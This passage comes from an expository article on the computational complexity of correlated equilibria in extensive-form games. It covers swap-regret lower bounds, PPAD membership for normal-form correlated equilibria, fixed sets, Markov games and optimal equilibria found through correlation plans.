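rounds, where c is a positive constant. The adversary chooses its whole sequence of payoffs in advance, without reacting to the learner. If the required gap shrinks like d^(−3/7), the two terms are equal, and the number of rounds is exponential in d^(1/14). The bound first appeared in a shorter paper by Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*.

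The proof relies on what the learner can know, so faster computers or better algorithms cannot get around the bound. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) extends the bound to learners who see only the payoff they receive. It also concludes that while T is below exp(c · d^(1/14)), no learner can guarantee total regret of order Tᵖ for any fixed p below 1.

The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows with the size of the tree, but it gives no useful figure for a particular tree. With a billion leaves, d^(1/14) is only 4.4, so even with c = 1 the bound would be just 80 rounds.

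### What the lower bound leaves open

The theorem concerns one learner facing payoffs that an adversary has designed. Players who coordinate can do much better. Two drivers who agree to take turns daring, as in the earlier example, have no swap regret from the start. Other players might use algorithms that work well together but fail against an adversary.

The theorem also doesn't apply to computing an NFCE by other means, such as a central algorithm that knows the whole tree. That problem is in PPAD, but it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. Players who must learn independently and need high accuracy have a practical fallback, which is to guard against linear deviations only. This takes polynomially many rounds.

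### Learners with limited computing time

At a fixed accuracy, the multi-level method takes polynomially many rounds. One might hope for far fewer, such as a power of the logarithm of the tree's size. In 2024, Peng and Rubinstein, in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, showed that this is probably impossible for learners that run in polynomial time. For some constant ε, such learners need at least

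2^((log |I|)^(1−o(1)))

rounds in three-player trees with |I| information sets. This grows faster than any power of log |I| and falls just short of a fixed power of |I|. The result holds even for an NFCCE, so it also covers the EFCE and the NFCE. Counterfactual regret methods need about |I| rounds for an NFCCE at fixed accuracy, which leaves little room for improvement.

The proof uses the fact that players who learn independently for T rounds produce a mixture of only T combinations of independent strategies. Peng and Rubinstein build a tree in which the players repeat a hard game many times. By watching each other's moves, the players can work out which of the T combinations the device picked. From then on, they learn nothing new about each other from their recommendations, so they must play close to a Nash equilibrium of the hard game. Learners that reached an approximate NFCCE in few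 rounds would thus solve a PPAD-complete problem.

Repetition alone would also allow equilibria that depend on threats of later punishment. A third player, called the Kibitzer, removes these equilibria by competing with one of the other two players in each repetition. The two rivals' scores are relative to each other, which cancels any advantage a player could gain in later repetitions.

The bound assumes that some PPAD problems of size n cannot be solved in n^polylog(n) steps. This assumption is stronger than PPAD ≠ P. Ioannis Anagnostides and three co-authors had earlier made a still stronger one, that PPAD-complete problems take exponential time, and their bound had an exponent of only about √(log |I|).

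### Games with private types or few good strategies

The multi-level method is much faster in Bayesian games, where each player sees a private type and then moves once. With K types and n actions, a player has nᴷ plans, so the general bound is (K · log n/ε²)^O(1/ε) rounds. Peng and Rubinstein remove K from this bound by running a separate learner for each type and combining the learners' choices independently. This works because the probability of each type stays the same from round to round, whereas in a longer game the probability of reaching an information set changes whenever other players change their strategies.

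In an auction where each bidder has 1,000 possible valuations and chooses one of ten bids, the number of rounds falls from 85 million to 85 at ε = 0.5, ignoring constants. The new guarantee is also stronger, because it limits what a bidder can gain at every valuation, while the general method limits only the average gain across valuations.

Buzaglo and colleagues study games in which only a few strategies are any good. Their motivating case is a debate between AI systems, where a strategy can be an entire argument and most sequences of words make no sense. They assume that each player has an unknown set of r strategies that earn more than the rest, whatever the opponent does. The learner starts with one strategy, adds best responses during the early rounds, and restarts a standard swap-regret method whenever its list grows. Total swap regret over T rounds is of order √(T · r³ · log r), regardless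 of how many strategies the game has. With r = 10, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 230,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

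## Computing a whole-strategy equilibrium by any method

A central computer that knows the whole tree may be able to find an NFCE faster, because the lower bound on learning rounds doesn't apply to it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left the difficulty of finding an NFCE open in 2008, when they published "ellipsoid against hope". In November 2026 Cheval and colleagues proved that the problem lies in PPAD for any number of players, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has yet proved that it is as hard or found a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

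For two players, membership in PPAD follows from older work. Every Nash equilibrium is an NFCE, and in the 1990s Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel showed how to compute an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player tree from its sequence form. This doesn't work for three or more players, because a game with whole-number payoffs may have no Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities, as Etessami (2014) points out in *The complexity of computing a (perfect) equilibrium*. An NFCE with rational probabilities always exists, because the constraints on an NFCE are linear with rational coefficients. Cheval and colleagues use an approximate Nash equilibrium to find a short list of plan combinations that is enough to build such an NFCE.

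### From an approximate Nash equilibrium to an exact device

The proof starts with behaviour strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Etessami showed that finding such strategies is in PPAD, even when ε is exponentially small in the size of the tree's description. His method treats each information set as a separate agent and, without listing plans, builds a continuous function on behaviour strategies. A small circuit can evaluate this function, and any strategy profile that the function leaves almost unchanged is an approximate equilibrium.

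If a device draws each player's plan independently from these strategies, a recommendation reveals nothing about the other players' plans. The same reply is best after every recommendation, so a player can gain at most ε in total. The device is then an approximate NFCE, but it may use an enormous number of combinations of plans.

The next step reduces the number of plans for each player. Suppose the contractor bids on 75% of easy jobs and 50% of hard jobs, and agrees to 40% of discount requests on easy jobs and 20% on hard jobs. If the contractor made each choice independently, it would use all nine reduced plans. It can use fewer by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 and using that number for every decision.

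| Random number | Probability | Easy job | Hard job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | Bid, agree | Bid, agree |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | Bid, agree | Bid, walk away |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 | Bid, walk away | Bid, walk away |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | Bid, walk away | Decline |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | Decline | Decline |

Every sequence keeps its weight. For example, "bid, agree" on an easy job has weight 0.3, which is 40% of 0.75. As with the contractor's coin toss before the game, the new links between easy and hard jobs don't matter. An information set with k actions adds at most k − 1 cuts to the range of the random number, so player i needs at most dᵢ + 1 plans, where

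dᵢ = Σ (number of actions at I − 1)

and the sum runs over the player's information sets I. In five rounds of Chicken, dᵢ is 341, so 342 plans replace 2³¹.

With two players, the device can list all pairs of the remaining plans, but the list can still be too long when there are more players. Suppose chance picks two of 100 drivers to play one round of Chicken, and neither knows who the other is. The tree has only 19,800 leaves and each driver has two plans, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of plans.

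To shorten the list, Cheval and colleagues keep only the numbers that determine whether a player gains by disobeying the device. For each plan that the device might recommend to player i, dᵢ numbers determine the gain from switching to any other plan, because payoffs are linear in the player's sequence weights. The total for all players is therefore at most D = Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1) numbers, which is 200 in the example. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points with D coordinates is also an average of at most D + 1 of those points. So 201 combinations, with suitable probabilities, give every deviation exactly the same gain as the full list of 2¹⁰⁰.

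The algorithm finds them by adding one player at a time. It keeps a list of partial combinations for the players added so far, extends each one with every plan of the next player, and computes the D numbers for each extended combination as if the remaining players drew independently. A linear program then finds new probabilities that give the same averages, with at most D + 1 of the probabilities positive. In the example, the list never has more than 402 entries.

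The final device needs at most

1 + Σ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1) ≤ 1 + N(N − 1)

combinations, where N is the number of leaves. The expression on the left can be much smaller. In the example with 100 drivers it is 201, while the one on the right is about 392 million. For five rounds of Chicken the two numbers are 233,245 and 1,047,553. Noah Stein had already shown in 2007 that equilibria with quadratic support exist, but not how to compute them within PPAD.

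The last step removes the remaining error. It treats the probabilities on the list as unknowns and uses a linear program to minimise t, the most that a player can gain by disobeying any single recommendation. As in the tests of a given device, the best-response recursion keeps the number of constraints polynomial. The smallest possible t is a fraction whose denominator cannot be arbitrarily large, so t is either zero or at least

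η = ((K + 1) · B)^(−(K + 1)).

Here K is the bound on the number of combinations, and B is the product of the denominators of all chance probabilities and payoffs, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The algorithm sets ε to η/2 at the start. The old probabilities then give a t of at most η/2, so the minimum t must be zero, and the linear program returns an exact NFCE.

For five rounds of Chicken, the formula can require an ε with about 740 million decimal places. The number of places is still polynomial in the size of the tree, which is enough for the theorem. In practice, one could start from a much rougher equilibrium and run the last linear program. If it returns t = 0, the device is exact, however rough the starting equilibrium was.

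The result makes it very unlikely that finding an NFCE is NP-hard. A search problem that always has a solution, and whose solutions are easy to check, can be NP-hard only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### Shorter lists for approximate equilibria

A device may need fewer combinations if it only has to be approximately obedient. In a two-player game with A actions per player, one can sample on the order of (log A)/ε² actions from each player's lottery in a Nash equilibrium and let each player choose uniformly from their own sample. Richard Lipton and colleagues showed in 2003 that some such samples form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Used as a device, this equilibrium has on the order of (log A)²/ε⁴ combinations.

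Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that, even with carefully chosen pairs, the fewest that are enough for an ordinary correlated equilibrium in the worst case is log² A/ε⁴, up to constant factors. For a coarse correlated equilibrium, log A/ε² pairs are enough. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of pairs by 16 for an ordinary correlated equilibrium, compared with 4 for a coarse one.

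The hard games are zero-sum, and each payoff is a win or a loss chosen at random. If a recommended action occurs with only a few of the opponent's actions, some other action will by luck beat most of them. Each recommended action therefore has to occur with about log A/ε² different actions of the opponent. The same holds for the opponent's recommended actions, which gives the square in the bound. The bound holds when ε is small enough but not below the order of √(log A)/A^(1/8). A record of sampled play with fewer distinct action combinations than the bound can't be an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium of these games, however the players chose their actions.

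The sampling method still works in a tree, with A as the number of plans, but the bound for an exact equilibrium is often smaller. For five rounds of Chicken at ε = 0.1, log² A/ε⁴ is about 4.6 million, ignoring constants, while 233,245 combinations are enough for an exact equilibrium. The lower bound doesn't carry over to trees, because it needs independent random payoffs for all pairs of actions. In the five-round tree, the payoffs at 1,024 leaves determine all 2⁶² cells of the matrix of reduced plans, so the cells can't be independent.

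### Hardness when the list must be short

Cheval and colleagues also proved that finding an NFCE is PPAD-complete for two-player trees if the device may use at most (d₁ + 1)(d₂ + 1) combinations. An equilibrium within this limit always exists, since independent draws from a Nash equilibrium provide one. The problem is also PPAD-complete if the limit is the larger of this number and |V|²/36, where |V| is the number of nodes.

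The proof starts from a two-player game in which each player has r actions and finding a Nash equilibrium with a gap of 1/r is PPAD-hard. The proof then builds a tree in which a public coin toss decides whether the players play this game or a matching game. In the matching game, each player picks one of m labels. Player 1 gets 1 if the labels match, and player 2 gets 1 if they don't.

Each label is a string of bits, and the players choose one bit at a time without seeing each other's current choice. Play ends as soon as they disagree. This binary tree has only 3m − 2 leaves, although there are m² pairs of labels.

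In every exact NFCE, a player who sees their whole plan still considers all m of the opponent's labels equally likely. Let p be the probability of a match. Player 1 could always pick the label that is most likely given the recommendation, which would match with probability at least 1/m, so obedience requires p ≥ 1/m. Player 2 could always pick the least likely label, so obedience also requires p ≤ 1/m. Both conditions can hold only if the opponent's labels are all equally likely given either player's recommendation.

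The device must therefore pair every plan it recommends to one player with at least m plans of the other. Suppose r = 10 and m = 8,192. The matching game alone uses 8,192² = 67,108,864 combinations, and the limit is 8,201² = 67,256,401. The device can therefore recommend at most 8,210 different plans to each player, only 18 more than the number of labels.

Nearly every label thus belongs to a single plan, which also fixes the player's action in the original game. Since the labels are independent, the actions in the original game must be almost independent too. If each player draws independently from the marginal distribution of their own recommendations, they play an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game. A method for finding the short device would therefore also solve the hard problem.

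Cheval and colleagues turn this into a general bound using entropy, a logarithmic measure of uncertainty. With at most κ combinations, the entropy of the pair of plans is at most log κ. Each player's plan leaves at least log m of uncertainty about the other's. What the two plans reveal about each other, their mutual information, is therefore at most

log κ − 2 · log m = log(κ/m²).

A standard inequality converts this into a Nash gap of at most √(½ · log(κ/m²)) in the original game. In the example, the gap is at most 0.033, below the required 1/r = 0.1.

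These trees are hard to solve only because of the limit. Without it, a linear program with r² unknowns finds a correlated equilibrium of the original game, and the device can add independent, uniformly random labels. Even doubling the limit raises the bound on the Nash gap in the example to about 0.59, which is too large for the proof. Whether finding an NFCE is PPAD-hard without a limit, or with a larger one, remains open.

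### Fixed sets

Proving hardness for general lists is difficult because mixtures of correlated equilibria are also correlated equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues explain that the usual ways of proving PPAD-hardness don't work for problems with this property. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) overcomes this obstacle for a broader class of games by generalising the idea of a fixed point, a point x with f(x) = x, which is the usual source of PPAD-hardness.

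A fixed set is a finite set of points in which each point is an average of the images f(x) of points in the set. The function f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has only one fixed point, 0.5, but {0, 1} is a fixed set because f swaps 0 and 1.

The link to games is an imitation game. Player 1 chooses a point x and receives −‖x − y‖², so she wants x to be close to player 2's point y. Player 2 receives −‖y − f(x)‖², so he wants y to be close to f(x). In a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, x = y = f(x), so x is a fixed point. In a correlated equilibrium, each recommended point must equal the average, given that recommendation, of the point the player is trying to match. Player 1's recommended points are then averages of player 2's, which are averages of the images of player 1's points under f. Player 1's points therefore form a fixed set.

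To show that fixed sets are hard to find, the researchers slow the function down. For a small α, let

f_α(x) = (1 − α) · x + α · f(x).

This function has the same fixed points as f, but each point moves only a fraction α of the distance it moved under f. With α = 0.1, the example becomes 0.8x + 0.1, which moves every point towards 0.5 instead of swapping 0 and 1. More generally, if k points form a cycle under a slow enough function, they must all lie close together. Because they are close together and their moves add up to zero, each is nearly a fixed point.

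When each point is an average of several images, the points can stay far apart even if the function is slowed. The construction therefore runs r copies of the function side by side at different speeds. A fixed set of the combined function uses the same averaging weights at every speed. We can read these weights as the probabilities of a random walk on the k points.

The entropy of the walk's endpoint increases with the walk's length but can't exceed log k. So at some speed, extending the walk to the corresponding length adds at most (log k)/r to the entropy. At that speed, the points that the walk is likely to reach from a given start are close together and their moves nearly cancel, so at least one of them is close to a fixed point of f. On the order of log k copies are enough, so the combined function doesn't have many more coordinates than the original one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied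 this argument after the researchers had proved hardness for sets with a constant number of points.

The theorem applies to functions f on a cube with d coordinates. For every constant C, there is a constant c > 0 such that finding a fixed set with at most d^C points and error at most d^(−c) is PPAD-hard. The hardness depends on how the limit on the number of points relates to the allowed error ε. If the number of points may grow as 1/ε, an easy method is to start anywhere, apply f about 1/ε times and use all the points visited.

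The same conditions apply to correlated equilibria of two-player games in which each player picks a point in the cube and has a concave quadratic payoff. These games also have a lower bound that doesn't depend on PPAD. Any algorithm that can only query payoffs needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d to find an equilibrium within these limits, even if it may fail with probability 1/3.

### From quadratic payoffs to general polytopes

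Payoffs in game trees are simpler than in the imitation game, because a player's payoff is linear in their own sequence weights when the other players' strategies are fixed. Anagnostides and colleagues extend their result to games with this property in which each strategy set is a polytope given by a list of linear inequalities.

Extra variables and constraints replace the squares in the payoffs. With m extra variables per coordinate, a short list of inequalities can describe a piecewise-linear approximation to x² with 2ᵐ pieces and an error of at most 4^(−(m+1)). Ten variables give 1,024 pieces and an error below one four-millionth. A constant number of additional players, whose payoffs reward them for copying player 1's point, make it possible to evaluate f without squaring any player's own variables.

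Let b be the length of the game's description. For every constant C, finding a correlated equilibrium with at most bᶜ′ combinations, again with c′ = C, is PPAD-hard in two settings:

- The allowed gap is exponentially small, of the form 2^(−poly(b)).
- The allowed gap is b^(−c) for some constant c > 0 that may depend on C, and a statement known as the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

The conjecture concerns circuits whose nodes have values between 0 and 1 and whose gates can feed back into each other. The task is to find values that satisfy the gates up to a small tolerance. For example, if a gate outputs 1 minus its input and that output is also its input, the value has to be close to 0.5. Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2015 that the task is PPAD-hard at a constant tolerance when every gate must be satisfied. Yakov Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that it stays hard when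 a constant fraction of the gates may be left unsatisfied.

*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) gives an equivalent version with simpler gates, which is easier to use in hardness proofs. The fraction has to be small enough, because Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found explicit fractions above which some versions of the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

OpenAI has claimed a proof of the conjecture. Human experts have not yet verified it, so Anagnostides and colleagues state their result as conditional on the conjecture. If the proof is correct, the hardness at a gap of b^(−c) needs no further assumption.

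The conjecture makes such a difference because it allows some gates to fail. If every gate must work, the average error has to shrink as the circuit grows, since a single bad gate has little effect on the average. The construction then needs polynomially many copies of the function, and the error it can tolerate shrinks exponentially with the number of copies. If some gates may fail, the average error can stay constant, and about log b copies are enough.

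Unless PPAD = P, these results rule out a method that lists an equilibrium in time polynomial in b and log(1/ε), as the ellipsoid method does for smaller sets of deviations. They don't rule out every method that runs in time polynomial in b and 1/ε, because such a method may return longer lists as ε shrinks, and the theorem covers longer lists only when the gap is smaller.

The problem could still be easy for game trees, which are a special case of the class that is hard in general. In a tree, a player's sequence weights only have to be nonnegative and add up correctly at each information set. The polytopes in the proof need other kinds of constraints, such as one variable being at most twice another.

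### Games in which everyone sees the state

There is a positive result for Markov games, in which all players always know the current state. In each of H stages they choose actions at the same time, collect payoffs and move to a new state, which may depend on their actions and on chance. Repeated Chicken is an example, with one state for each round. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, compute an ε-approximate NFCE in time

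S · (AH/ε)^O(n),

times a polynomial in the number of digits in the input. Here S is the number of states, A the largest number of actions per player, and n the number of players. For a fixed n this is polynomial in everything, including 1/ε.

Backward induction, which solves the last stage first and replaces each state with its expected payoffs, fails here. The following entry game shows why. Player 1 can stop and receive 5/4, or enter a game in which both players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0.

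A device that tosses a coin between the two concerts gives player 1 an average of 3/2 in the second stage, which is more than the 5/4 from stopping, so the recommendation from backward induction is to enter. But in an NFCE, player 1 sees the whole plan before moving. If the plan is Stravinsky, entering yields only 1, while stopping yields 5/4. Stopping in that case raises player 1's average payoff by 1/8, so the device isn't an NFCE. It is an EFCE, because in an EFCE player 1 learns the recommended concert only after entering.

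The remedy is to use a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, which Sylvain Sorin studied in 1998, at every state. A player's expected payoff from obeying must be the same after every recommendation, so learning the recommendation early doesn't change the payoff the player expects from that state. In the concert game, always recommending Bach meets this condition, and player 1 is then certain to get 2 by entering. A coin toss would also meet it if each player got the same payoff from both concerts.

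To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm guesses each player's constant payoff from a grid and solves a linear program for each guess. A Nash equilibrium always satisfies the condition, so at least one guess succeeds. The algorithm repeats this at every state, working back from the last stage. The device then draws the recommendations at different states independently, so a player who knows their whole plan learns nothing about one state from the recommendation at another, and the values from the backward induction remain correct. Errors add up over the stages, so the grid needs a spacing of ε/H.

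For five rounds of Chicken with payoffs scaled to a total of at most 1 and ε = 0.1, the spacing is 0.02. That gives 51² = 2,601 guesses for each of the five states, or at most 13,005 linear programs with four unknowns each. The guarantee for the multi-level learning method required 10⁶⁶ rounds to reach the same accuracy. But with ten players, there would be about 10¹⁷ guesses per state.

The condition can also exclude good devices. In a single round of Chicken, only the three Nash equilibria satisfy it. The device from the first example fails it because a driver expects a payoff of 4 after "yield" and 7 after "dare". In repeated play, the per-round device avoids the problem in another way, by giving the same recommendation after every history.

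The poor scaling with n is hard to avoid if the recommendations at different states must be independent. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding such an NFCE is PPAD-hard even with two stages. This holds for many players with two actions each and a gap of order 1/n, and for three players with an exponentially small gap. Devices that link recommendations across states, as the per-round device does, might avoid this hardness.

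The method doesn't extend to trees with hidden information, because backward induction needs to solve each later part of the game separately. In the hiring game, the company sees a letter but not the applicant's type. How much it gains by hiring depends on how often strong and weak applicants send that letter, which the device sets at the earlier move. So the company's information set has no fixed value until the rest of the device is known. Even for two-player trees, it remains open whether an approximate NFCE can be found in time polynomial in the size of the tree and 1/ε.

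## Finding the best equilibrium instead of any

The search and learning methods described so far return whichever equilibrium they reach, and some equilibria are much better than others. In two rounds of Chicken with the payoffs added up, using the best one-round device twice gives the drivers a total of 21. A better device recommends that both drivers yield in the first round, then uses the best one-round device in the second. If one driver dares in the first round, the device recommends that the other dare in the second. A driver who dares early therefore gains 1 but loses an average of 5.25 − 2 = 3.25 in the second round, so both drivers obey and their total is 12 + 10.5 = 22.5. No EFCE does better, because no round can total more than 12, and the last round can't total more than 10.5 without a later round in which to punish deviations. Over five rounds, the same approach gives 58.5 instead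 of 52.5.

To find such a device, we maximise an objective that has a fixed value at each leaf, such as the total payoff, one player's payoff or the income of whoever runs the device. The objective and the obedience constraints are linear in the device's probabilities. The difficulty is describing those probabilities without listing every combination of plans.

### Probabilities for pairs of sequences

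For two players, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges replaced the list with a correlation plan, a table whose entry ξ(σ₁, σ₂) is the probability that the device's plan for player 1 contains the sequence σ₁ and its plan for player 2 contains σ₂. Two information sets are connected if a single play of the game can pass through both. The table includes a pair of sequences only if their last actions belong to connected information sets or one of the sequences is empty, which leaves out most pairs.

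In the building example with only easy jobs, a device tosses a coin. On heads, it recommends that the contractor bid and agree to a discount and that the client ask for one. On tails, it recommends that the contractor bid but walk away from a discount and that the client accept the bid. The device's correlation plan is as follows.

| Contractor's sequence | Client: empty | Client: accept | Client: ask for a discount |
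|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Decline** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bid** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Bid, agree** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Bid, walk away** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The table has to satisfy consistency constraints. In every row, "accept" and "ask for a discount" add up to the entry in the first column. In every column, "decline" and "bid" add up to the top entry, and the last two entries add up to the one for "bid". In general,

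ξ(∅, ∅) = 1

Σₐ ξ(σ₁a, σ₂) = ξ(σ₁, σ₂),

where the sum runs over the actions at an information set that follows σ₁ and the table includes the pairs involved. The same equations hold with the players exchanged.

The table is also enough to test obedience. A client who is told to accept gets 2 · ξ(bid, accept) = 1 by obeying. Asking for a discount instead would bring 4 · ξ(bid agree, accept) = 0, because the contractor's plan is then to walk away. "Accept" and "agree" never occur together when both players obey, but the probability of that pair determines whether the client would gain by disobeying. More generally, when a player refuses a recommendation, the probability of then reaching a leaf depends on chance, the player's own new choices, and a single table entry, the one for the refused recommendation and the opponent's sequence leading to that leaf. The best-response inequalities for an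 EFCE are therefore linear in ξ.

For five rounds of Chicken, the table has 12,745 entries instead of 4.6 × 10¹⁸ combinations of plans. Including the unknowns for best responses, the linear program has about 19,000 unknowns and 26,000 constraints, which standard software can handle. The same table works for an EFCCE or an NFCCE, with different obedience constraints.

This program gives the right answer only if every table that satisfies the consistency constraints comes from an actual device. Von Stengel and Forges proved that this condition holds for two-player games without chance moves, so the program finds the best EFCE in those games in polynomial time.

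### How private chance moves break the constraints

Suppose two players each toss a coin and see only their own result. Each then names a colour, red or blue. If both coins show heads, both players get 1 if their colours differ. In the other three cases, both get 1 if their colours match. Otherwise, they get 0.

A plan names one colour for heads and one for tails. To succeed whenever at least one coin shows tails, each player's colour for heads must match the other's colour for tails, and their colours for tails must match each other. All four colours are then the same, so the players fail when both coins show heads. Every pair of plans therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases, and no device can give the players more than 3/4 on average.

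The consistency constraints don't rule out a payoff of 1. Consider a table that, in each of the four cases, gives probability 1/2 to each of the two successful pairs of colours and 0 to the others. This table satisfies the constraints because each colour has probability 1/2 for each player, whatever their coin shows. The linear program therefore returns a payoff of 1, which no device can achieve. Each constraint involves only a few sequences, and the contradiction appears only when all four cases are combined.

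With private chance moves, the program therefore gives an upper bound that may not be exact. The hiring game has the same pattern of connections, because either type of applicant can send either letter, but there the bound is exact. In an EFCE, the company can get at most 6.5, which the original password device achieves. The applicant can get at most 4, which requires giving weak applicants the password two times in three.

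### Chance moves that both players see

If both players in the colour game saw both coins, each player would have four information sets, and each set would be connected to only one of the opponent's. The device could then choose colours separately for each pair of coin results, and the players would always succeed. Farina and Sandholm (2020), in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, prove that the consistency constraints are exact in every two-player tree where both players observe all chance moves, so finding the best EFCE, EFCCE or NFCCE in these trees takes polynomial time.

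Their proof fills in the table step by step, starting with ξ(∅, ∅) = 1. Each later step either splits an existing entry among the actions at an information set or adds up existing entries. If these steps fill the whole table, each corner of the set of valid tables contains only zeros and ones. Such a corner describes a single combination of plans, and every other valid table is a mixture of corners, so a device can produce it. The impossible table for the colour game is a corner with entries of 1/2.

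The procedure fails when it has split two entries independently and a later constraint requires their parts to have the same sum. Farina and Sandholm trace this failure to a pattern they call a triangle. It consists of two information sets of player 1 that follow the same sequence of player 1's actions and two of player 2 that follow the same sequence of player 2's actions, with at least three of the four possible connections between the two pairs. The constraints are exact in any tree without a triangle, and a program can check for triangles in polynomial time. Some trees with private chance moves have no triangles. For example, if only player 1 sees a coin flip and player 2 makes a single choice without observing anything, player 2 has only one information set, and a triangle needs two.

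### Limited hidden information

*Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear program to any number of players and to private chance moves by treating the device as an extra player. The device's moves are its recommendations, and it has one information set for each information set in the original tree. Because it must not pass information between players, it lacks perfect recall, and its strategies generally have no short sequence form.

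Their algorithm restores perfect recall by making the description longer. It groups nodes that the device must still treat together because they share an information set or lead to a shared one later. It then chooses recommendations for each whole group at once. This produces a network with one route for each way the device could behave, and a linear program can optimise over mixtures of these routes.

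The size of this network depends on k, a measure of hidden information. A public state is a set of nodes at the same depth that the players' information sets link together, so that no public observation separates them. Each public state has some number of different information sets that players most recently passed through, and k is the largest such number. If each of n players receives one of T private types and everything afterwards is public, k = nT.

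One fact about each of these k information sets is enough to describe the device's behaviour in a public state. Let b be the largest number of actions at a node and d the depth of the tree.

- For an NFCCE, either the device's plan does not lead to the information set or it recommends one of at most b actions there, which gives b + 1 possibilities.
- For an EFCCE, the player may also have refused the device at any of several earlier points, which raises the number to at most b + d − 1.
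- For an EFCE, the record must include which recommendation the player refused, for a total of at most bd.

The linear program therefore grows at most like (b + 1)ᵏ, (b + d − 1)ᵏ or (bd)ᵏ, times a polynomial in the size of the tree. If two players have two types each, and the tree has two actions per decision and a depth of ten, these factors are 81, 14,641 and 160,000. With ten types each, the third factor, which applies to an EFCE, is about 10²⁶.

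In experiments with three players, the running time depended on hidden information as well as on the number of leaves.

| Game | Leaves | k | Best NFCCE | Best EFCCE | Best EFCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of a bridge hand, all cards visible | 379,008 | 3 | 13 s | 29 s | 17 s |
| Leduc poker | 8,762 | 6 | 2 s | 35 s | 51 s |
| Kuhn poker with five ranks | 780 | 15 | 18 s | 50 s | 39 s |
| End of a bridge hand, 50 possible deals | 10,300 | 15 | 104 s | 100 s | 91 s |

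In the Leduc game, the highest payoff player 1 could get was 2.45 in an NFCCE, 1.30 in an EFCCE and 0.88 in an EFCE.

The depth d probably can't be removed from the bounds for EFCE and EFCCE. Zhang and colleagues show this by building a game tree from a graph. In the game, chance privately gives each player a number from 1 to k, and the device's plan picks a vertex for each player and number. The objective is highest when the plan picks the same vertex for equal numbers and adjacent vertices for different ones. It can reach its full value only if the graph has k vertices that are all adjacent to each other. An algorithm that runs in time f(k) times a fixed power of the tree's size would therefore find such vertices equally fast, and most researchers believe that no algorithm can.

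One argument for this belief was that it followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026 refuted. The belief may still be correct, but that argument no longer supports it. The result also concerns the general task of optimising over a device's strategies. It applies to every method Zhang and colleagues know of for finding the best EFCE, but it might not apply to a method that exploits the special form of the obedience constraints.

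### How hard the general problem is

Complexity theorists usually study the threshold problem of deciding whether some equilibrium reaches at least a given value. In the July 2026 version of their study of optimal equilibria, Cheval and colleagues settle how hard this problem is for most versions of correlated equilibrium. The table also includes a later result for the NFCE.

| Version | Two players, no chance moves | Two players, with chance moves | Any number of players, with chance moves |
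|---|---|---|---|
| EFCE, EFCCE, NFCCE | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| AFCE, AFCCE | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| NFCE | NP-hard | NP-hard | EXPTIME-complete |
| Nash equilibrium | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For the EFCE, the proposed solution is a list of combinations of plans. The goal and the obedience constraints depend on only polynomially many probabilities, even with many players, because only one player deviates at a time. As in the search for any NFCE, Carathéodory's theorem therefore implies that a short list is enough, and a linear program finds the weights. The hard part is finding the list. The same argument works for the agent-form and coarse versions.

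The agent-form versions are hard even without chance moves. Cheval and colleagues show this with a game based on a logical formula made up of clauses, where a clause is true if at least one of its conditions on the variables holds. A spoiler can end the game at once or pick a clause and then one of its conditions. The other player sees only which variable the condition concerns and sets that variable to true or false. The spoiler gets −1 if it ends the game or if the condition holds, and 0 otherwise. To reach the highest total payoff, the spoiler must always get −1.

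In an AFCE, a spoiler who ignores the device's advice on which clause to pick still follows its advice on the condition. If some assignment makes the whole formula true, the device can always recommend a condition that holds, so the spoiler gains nothing. If no assignment does, every combination of plans leaves some clause in which the recommended condition fails, and a spoiler who picks clauses at random gains on average. Finding the best AFCE therefore determines whether the formula can be satisfied. This construction does not work for an EFCE, where a spoiler who disobeys can also choose the condition.

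An optimal NFCE can require an exponentially long list. Cheval and colleagues show this with a tree in which chance picks one of many short tests.

1. One player's plan gives a value, true or false, to each of n variables.
2. Each variable has its own checker, whose tests ask for the values of all earlier variables. The goal requires correct answers, so the checker's plan must contain those values.
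3. Another test offers the checker an even bet on the value of their own variable. The goal requires the checker to decline.

A checker who has read the whole plan knows all the earlier values, so they will decline the bet only if the next value is still equally likely to be true or false. This holds for every variable, so the device must draw all 2ⁿ assignments with equal probability. With 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ assignments, although the tree's size is only polynomial in n. In an EFCE, a checker sees only the instruction for the current test and can't use the other instructions to predict the value.

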